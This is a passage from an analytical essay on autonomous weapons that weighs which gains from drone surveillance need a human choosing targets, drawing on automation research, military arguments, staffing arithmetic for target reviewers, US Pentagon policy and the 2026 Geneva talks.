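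Fibre-optic cables don't remove every reason to do without an operator. Each cable-controlled drone still needs a pilot, and pilots have become prime targets. To hit moving vehicles beyond a cable's reach, an operator needs a satellite link or a chain of radio relays. Molfar thinks Russia's lack of a network like Starlink is one reason it is pursuing weapons that can search for moving targets on their own. Armies therefore have the strongest reason to do without an operator when they strike deep behind the front, where they also have the fewest other ways to see what the weapon did.

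There the commander may have to rely on satellites, intercepted messages or the enemy's publicity. Ukraine's emergency service posted pictures of the damaged gas station on Facebook. The Russians would have learned from them that a drone had reached the area and missed the tanks. But an army that depends on such posts will learn mostly about attacks on cities, and only what the other side chooses to show.

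### Supervisors who stop following

Suppose every drone that selects its own targets has a perfect video link, and one supervisor watches several drones at once and can stop any of them. He has as much information on his screens as a pilot would, but he may understand less of it.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a series of decisions about navigating a car journey, with different amounts of help from a computer. One group decided everything themselves. Three others received recommendations, had to consent to the computer's choice, or could only veto it. For a fifth group, the computer made every decision. The computer then failed, and everyone had to continue without it.

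People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had been deciding for themselves. They had noticed the basic facts about as well, but they did worse on questions about what those facts meant. Endsley calls this understanding the second level of awareness. People with intermediate amounts of control lost less of it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that watching a decision takes less thought than making one.

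*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance while everything worked, but it also tended to reduce people's awareness and make them worse at coping when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear when a system went from helping people interpret information to choosing an action for them. For drones, that is roughly the difference between putting a labelled box around a truck and deciding to attack it.

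Professionals may resist the effect better than students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among nuclear power plant operators in realistic simulators and did not find it. The operators knew their plant well and worked in teams. A supervisor who spent years flying drones before moving to ones that select their own targets might do similarly well, but later recruits will never have chosen targets themselves.

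On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile homing in on its radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider airspace picture, which might have shown them that the aircraft was friendly.

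## Which gains from surveillance need a human choosing targets?

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming at them. A crew watching three trucks parked under trees may have all morning. People who argue for autonomous weapons tend to think of urgent cases like the first, while people who argue against them tend to think of slower cases like the second. Surveillance helps in both, but relying on a person to decide is a much greater disadvantage when there is only a minute to do it.

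### What removing the person adds

In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2023 essay, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula makes one of the fuller military cases for autonomous weapons. He expects them to strike more accurately, misidentify fewer targets, and help the United States deter its enemies. But some of these benefits come from better sensors or longer flights, and others from software that could just as well advise a person choosing the targets.

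Deptula's best example of accuracy involves no autonomous weapon. When he commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, Iraqi troops had placed anti-aircraft weapons close to sites that the law of war protects. He ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and do little damage beyond what they hit. The attacks required precise guidance and people who knew what stood next to each target, but not weapons that could select targets. He also counts the Javelin anti-tank missile as an example of autonomy in weapons, but a soldier selects the target by locking the missile on to one vehicle before firing.

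Deptula relies on automatic target recognition, software that classifies what a sensor detects, to reduce misidentification. The software doesn't get tired, hungry or frightened, and he thinks a well-designed system could consistently recommend lawful decisions. But it can make those recommendations to a person. Over Uruzgan, a program that reported children directly to the ground commander, who would still have decided whether to attack, might have helped a great deal, because the Predator's pilot could not have changed the report to "possible" children.

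Taking the decision away from the officer would reduce mistakes only if the software made fewer alone than with a person checking it. That may be true when the software is matching radar signals, and it could be true of other targets, but Deptula's essay gives no error rates. Even with error rates, someone would have to decide which errors matter most. An officer who rejects 18 correct targets to spare eight wrong ones lowers accuracy, but most people would still want him to do it if the eight were family homes.

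Deptula adds that uncrewed aircraft can loiter for a long time, which allows more observation before anyone fires. A remotely piloted Reaper can already do this, so the benefit comes from the aircraft and doesn't require autonomy. The point is also hard to reconcile with his claim that autonomy is valuable because it completes the kill chain faster, since an aircraft that can watch a truck for an hour can usually wait two minutes while a person looks at the picture.

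For deterrence, he points to collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is building to fly alongside crewed fighters. They should cost less than fighters, so the Air Force could buy more of them, and no pilot would die when an enemy shot one down. Those advantages come from leaving out the cockpit, so a pilot in a nearby fighter could still pick the targets over a short-range link, at least until there were too many jets for one person to follow.

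Near the end of his essay, Deptula quotes a list from the United Nations talks in Geneva of five ways autonomous technology could protect civilians:

- weapons that destroy or disable themselves
- better awareness of where civilians are
- better predictions of what an attack will do
- better identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets
- less need to shoot immediately in self-defence

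Only the item on identification and engagement mentions selecting targets, and software could help with that by advising a person.

Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate, because by definition they can select targets, but they can select the wrong ones. In the earlier example, the weapon searching for one launcher among 50 ordinary trucks almost always selected a target, and about 40 percent of the time it hit the wrong truck.

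His argument about speed is harder to answer. He thinks the United States is racing China and Russia to make decisions faster, and that refusing to compete would be like giving up combat aircraft. Even if he is right, an army still has to work out which decisions are too urgent for a person to make.

### Keeping robots but not the choice

Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots when it began in 2013. The campaign wanted to ban weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, but it did not oppose military robots or even greater autonomy in general. It accepted that autonomous weapons might make attacks faster and more accurate and reduce the risk to soldiers, but argued that armies could get the same benefits from systems that people still meaningfully controlled.

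That reply works for most of Deptula's examples but is weaker on speed, because human control takes time. The campaign also argued that losing human control would outweigh any advantages. Evidence about hit rates can't settle whether that is true, because the answer depends on how much people value having a human make the decision.

The campaign wanted to prohibit research on technology that could be used only for fully autonomous weapons. That proposal has become harder to apply, because by 2026 very little technology fitted the description. The Ukrainian researchers at Molfar think a drone that can recognise targets needs no new hardware or software to attack them without an operator's confirmation. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some American weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy.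 A rule would therefore have to cover how armies use such weapons, which is much harder to verify than what they build.

The campaign preferred a complete ban to limits on where armies could use the weapons, because it expected commanders to stretch any limits in a crisis. Automatic missile interceptors are some evidence against this, since they have stayed close to their original purpose for more than 40 years. But interceptors have little other use, while a drone that recognises trucks would be useful on almost any battlefield, so commanders would be more tempted to stretch the rules.

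### A machine that can wait

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood accepts, for the sake of argument, nearly everything supporters claim about autonomous weapons. He then argues that those claims undermine the case for making the weapons lethal.

Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that robots would not commit crimes out of anger. Wood cites a 2006 survey of American troops who had served in Iraq, in which 7 percent of marines and 4 percent of soldiers admitted harming noncombatants unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. These figures support keeping angry, armed troops away from civilians. Remote control should provide part of this benefit too, since a Reaper crew can work from another continent.

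Supporters also say that a robot does not need to protect itself. If it cannot tell whether a boy is holding a rifle or a toy, it can move closer and look, taking a risthat no one could reasonably ask of a soldier. Wood argues that a machine that sees and aims so well, and can risk being shot at, has little need to kill anyone. The 1977 protocol forbids weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and Wood thinks lethal autonomous weapons would probably violate that rule because the killing would be unnecessary. He adds that governments must show that a weapon complies before they deploy it, so these weapons would be unlawful at least until their makers had tested them adequately.

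The argument is most convincing for machines that can get close and use limited force. A ground robot might one day be able to shoot out a tyre. A drone carrying a Hellfire missile several kilometres up cannot do that, and an FPV drone carrying explosives can only explode or fly on.

The legal step is also disputed. Military lawyers commonly read the rule as limiting how a weapon injures people, while still allowing a soldier to kill an enemy fighter he might have captured. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued in 2009 guidance that armies should use no more force than the circumstances require, but some of the experts it consulted disagreed.

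Someone who rejects Wood's conclusion can still use his premise. If a machine can safely wait for a better view, it can often use that time to send the picture to a person. Supporters therefore have less reason to remove the person the longer they expect these weapons to be able to wait.

### When there is no time to ask

Knowing where a target is doesn't help if it has gone, or has already struck, before anyone can act. The clearest cases are at sea. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 27 km away, flying five metres above the water at 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 90 seconds. One flying three times as fast will arrive in 30. If eight of the faster missiles arrive together, a crew that had to approve each shot would have less than four seconds per missile. The crew can decide in advance to switch on the automatic defences, but it can't sensibly review each target.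 These missiles are also fairly easy to identify, because airliners don't fly that low over the sea.

On land, the share of targets an army loses while a human reviews them depends on how long the targets stay in view. If targets are equally likely to vanish at any moment, as in the earlier comparison of a Reaper with a distant jet, the army loses the following shares during a two-minute review.

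| Average time in view | Targets lost during the review |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3% |
| 20 minutes | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 33% |
| 1 minute | 86% |

On land, the targets that leave the least time for human review are often those for which an army most needs it. The delay matters little for a parked launcher but a great deal for a man running between two houses, who is also much harder to identify than a missile skimming the waves.

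The table also assumes that nothing else happens during the review. If an attack drone takes eight minutes to reach the launcher, an officer could spend most of that time checking the picture without delaying the strike. He would need a working link to call the drone off, or the drone would need instructions to turn back if it received no message.

Jamming can break the link between a drone and its operator. A drone that can still send video may be unable to receive even a yes or no from the operator. Terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables solve much of this problem near the front, and a weapon needs only coordinates to hit a bridge far behind it. But against moving targets beyond the reach of any link, an army may have to choose between using a weapon that selects its own targets and not attacking.

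### A hundred drones and twenty reviewers

Even with perfect links, there may be too many targets for people to check. Suppose 100 surveillance drones each flag six objects an hour, and an officer takes two minutes to review each one. That comes to 1,200 minutes of work every hour, which would keep 20 officers busy. In general,

reviewers needed = drones × objects flagged per drone per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

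If software filters out the 90 percent of objects that look least like targets, that leaves 60 alerts an hour, which two officers have just enough time to review. In practice the army would need three or four officers, because alerts don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and some reviews take longer than others, two officers will fall further and further behind. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 50 seconds per alert with three officers and about ten seconds with four.

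The drawback is that the filter can discard real targets. Suppose 30 of the 600 objects flagged each hour are real targets and the filter passes 27 of them. Real targets now make up 45 percent of what the officers see instead of 5 percent, which makes their job much easier. But the filter discards three real targets an hour, or 72 a day, before anyone looks at them.

The army could track how many targets the filter wrongly discards by having officers check a random one in 20 of the discarded objects. That would add 27 reviews an hour, nearly a full workload for one more officer. In a week, the officers would find about 25 missed targets, enough for a rough estimate of the total.

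The 60 alerts that get through include 33 objects that aren't targets. If the army sent weapons at every alert without review, it would need three or four fewer officers but would attack 33 wrong objects an hour. A stricter filter would reduce that number but also miss more real targets. The officers' review allows the army to use a loose filter safely, assuming they catch most of its mistakes.

The army could also keep all 20 officers and give each of the 60 alerts 20 minutes. With 1,000 drones and the same filter, it would need about 20 officers to spend two minutes on each alert, which is few for a force that large. Most attack drones in Ukraine now need their own pilot. If software flew the drones and people only approved the targets, the army would still save most of that labour. The number of drones is therefore a weaker argument for removing people than it first appears.

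Human review can be too slow when many targets appear at once. If 100 objects appear within a minute, three officers will need more than an hour to review them. An army can accept that delay if the objects are parked trucks, but not if they are drones flying at its headquarters.

### Which gains survive

| Function | Does the gain survive without human selection? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
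| Finding | Yes | Whether the drone can report what it finds |
| Tracking | Mostly | Whether the software loses or confuses the target |
| Identifying | Only for some targets | How different the target looks from civilian objects |
| Judging harm to civilians | Only in part | Whether a commander can set the right limits before launch |
| Acting in time | Yes, and it can increase | How long the target stays in view, and whether the link works |
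| Assessing | Often not | Whether video, a second drone or a recording is available |

Finding and tracking do not require anyone to select a target, so armies can automate both without settling the debate over autonomous weapons. An unarmed drone can search an area by itself, label what it sees and follow a vehicle until a person has time to look. An attack drone that selects its own target may use the same software, but it destroys its camera when it strikes. Long surveillance can also reveal a household's routine, but this helps only if someone who knows the routine can choose the target or set limits for the weapon.

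Identification varies most in how much it needs a human. A weapon can recognise a warship far from any port, or an air defence radar that is transmitting, with little help. Tanks are harder to recognise, partly because crews cover them with nets and branches, but a tank close to the front usually belongs to one of the two armies. In a village where fighters wear the same clothes as everyone else, a person's appearance may reveal very little about whether they are a fighter. Better recognition would help a person or a weapon there, but neither could rely on it alone.

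Removing the person doesn't improve damage assessment, and losing the video makes it worse and makes it harder to find out why a mistake happened. Investigators of the Kabul strike reviewed the video and found a child who had been visible two minutes before the launch. If a weapon sends nothing back, investigators may have only its instructions and the wreck. Wood thinks there are compelling replies to the claim that nobody could be held responsible for what such weapons do. But even if a commander is responsible in principle, without a record of what the weapon detected it is hard to judge whether he acted reasonably.

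### Judging what the camera shows

Even when a target has been correctly identified as military, the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Suppose the rocket launcher is parked beside the farmhouse. Software can estimate how far fragments will fly and count the people outside, but the military advantage of destroying the launcher depends on what it is about to do. The advantage is large if the commander's brigade is on the bridge, and much smaller if the last truck crossed an hour ago. A weapon launched before the crossing ended would not have the information that it had ended unless someone could send it.

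The philosopher Robert Sparrow has long doubted that machines can make judgements that depend on context. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), he thought armies could ethically use weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender if the weapons struck soon after launch, because the targets would have little chance to surrender. A weapon that searches for hours is more troubling, because soldiers may drop their rifles or abandon a damaged vehicle while it is in the air. Staying overhead longer helps a human crew understand more, but it also increases what an autonomous weapon has to interpret by itself.

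One answer is that these are technical problems that better software could solve, but the software would need to be tested on surrender specifically. Wood notes that supporters can point to rapid progress in recognising faces, and software has improved a great deal since he and Sparrow wrote. But recognising a man's face doesn't help determine whether he has his hands up because he is surrendering, stretching or signalling to a friend.

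Another answer is that people also judge context badly. The helicopter crews over Uruzgan noticed the brightly coloured clothing only after they had started shooting. A fair test would compare the weapon with real crews, not with an ideal soldier. It would still have to include situations new to the software, where the software's mistakes could be very different from a person's.

A commander can also make some of the judgements before launch. For example, he could program the weapon not to attack if it detects anyone within 100 metres of the target, which does not require it to weigh lives against military advantage. The rule would prevent some attacks that a person could lawfully approve, and an enemy could exploit it by parking next to houses. It also protects only the people the sensor detects, and surveillance can miss people, as in the Kabul strike, where the team reported two adults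 near the car and the missile killed ten people.

A weapon designed to stop when it is unsure may not stop when it should, because recognition software can be confident and wrong. Sparrow's doubts therefore matter little for a weapon that intercepts missiles, which has almost no context to judge. They matter much more for one that hunts trucks among farms, and most for weapons that target people. Sparrow also objects that such weapons violate the dignity of the people they attack, which greater accuracy would not change.

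### The American rules

US policy mainly distinguishes between armed and unarmed systems. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, does not apply to unarmed platforms, whether remotely controlled or autonomous. CNAS (2023) explains that a change of wording that year made this clearer, and gives the example of an unarmed surveillance drone. The military can therefore automate much of finding and tracking without the directive's reviews. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which may exempt software that only proposes targets on a map.

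Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop.

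The directive requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator, and if it has also lost its link to the operator, it can only stop.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before they enter service. The exceptions are largely for cases where speed matters. Weapons that defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise don't need this approval, provided an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. A similar exception covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Neither exception would cover the Harpy, which searches for radars far from its crew.

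Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that senior officials can waive the review for urgent military need. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

These rules may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put many of the existing requirements into law. It would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and receive adequate monitoring data. The system would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

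The records would help make up for the information lost when a weapon selects its own targets. A drone that flies out of contact and destroys itself would have great difficulty meeting such requirements unless another aircraft relayed its data. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

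The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes it as a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, but the word "autonomous" in its name doesn't establish who will choose those systems' targets.

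### Talks in Geneva

Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

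The main legal dispute was whether the existing law of war is enough. Russia argued that it already covers autonomous technology, while the United States preferred voluntary rules. Most participating governments thought that the people who wrote the existing law had not considered machines that choose targets.

Magnus Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording weakened on the last night of talks. He publishes with Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, delegates were still discussing a text under which states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30, states would only "elaborate" an instrument, and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

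A group of experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it legally binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

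Countries that want a binding treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. They would not need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of both earlier treaties.

The talks concern weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator. An agreement limited to these weapons would not restrict surveillance drones or software that nominates targets for a person to approve. It would therefore preserve most of the benefits of surveillance, but it would not stop an officer from approving the software's nominations after a few seconds' thought.
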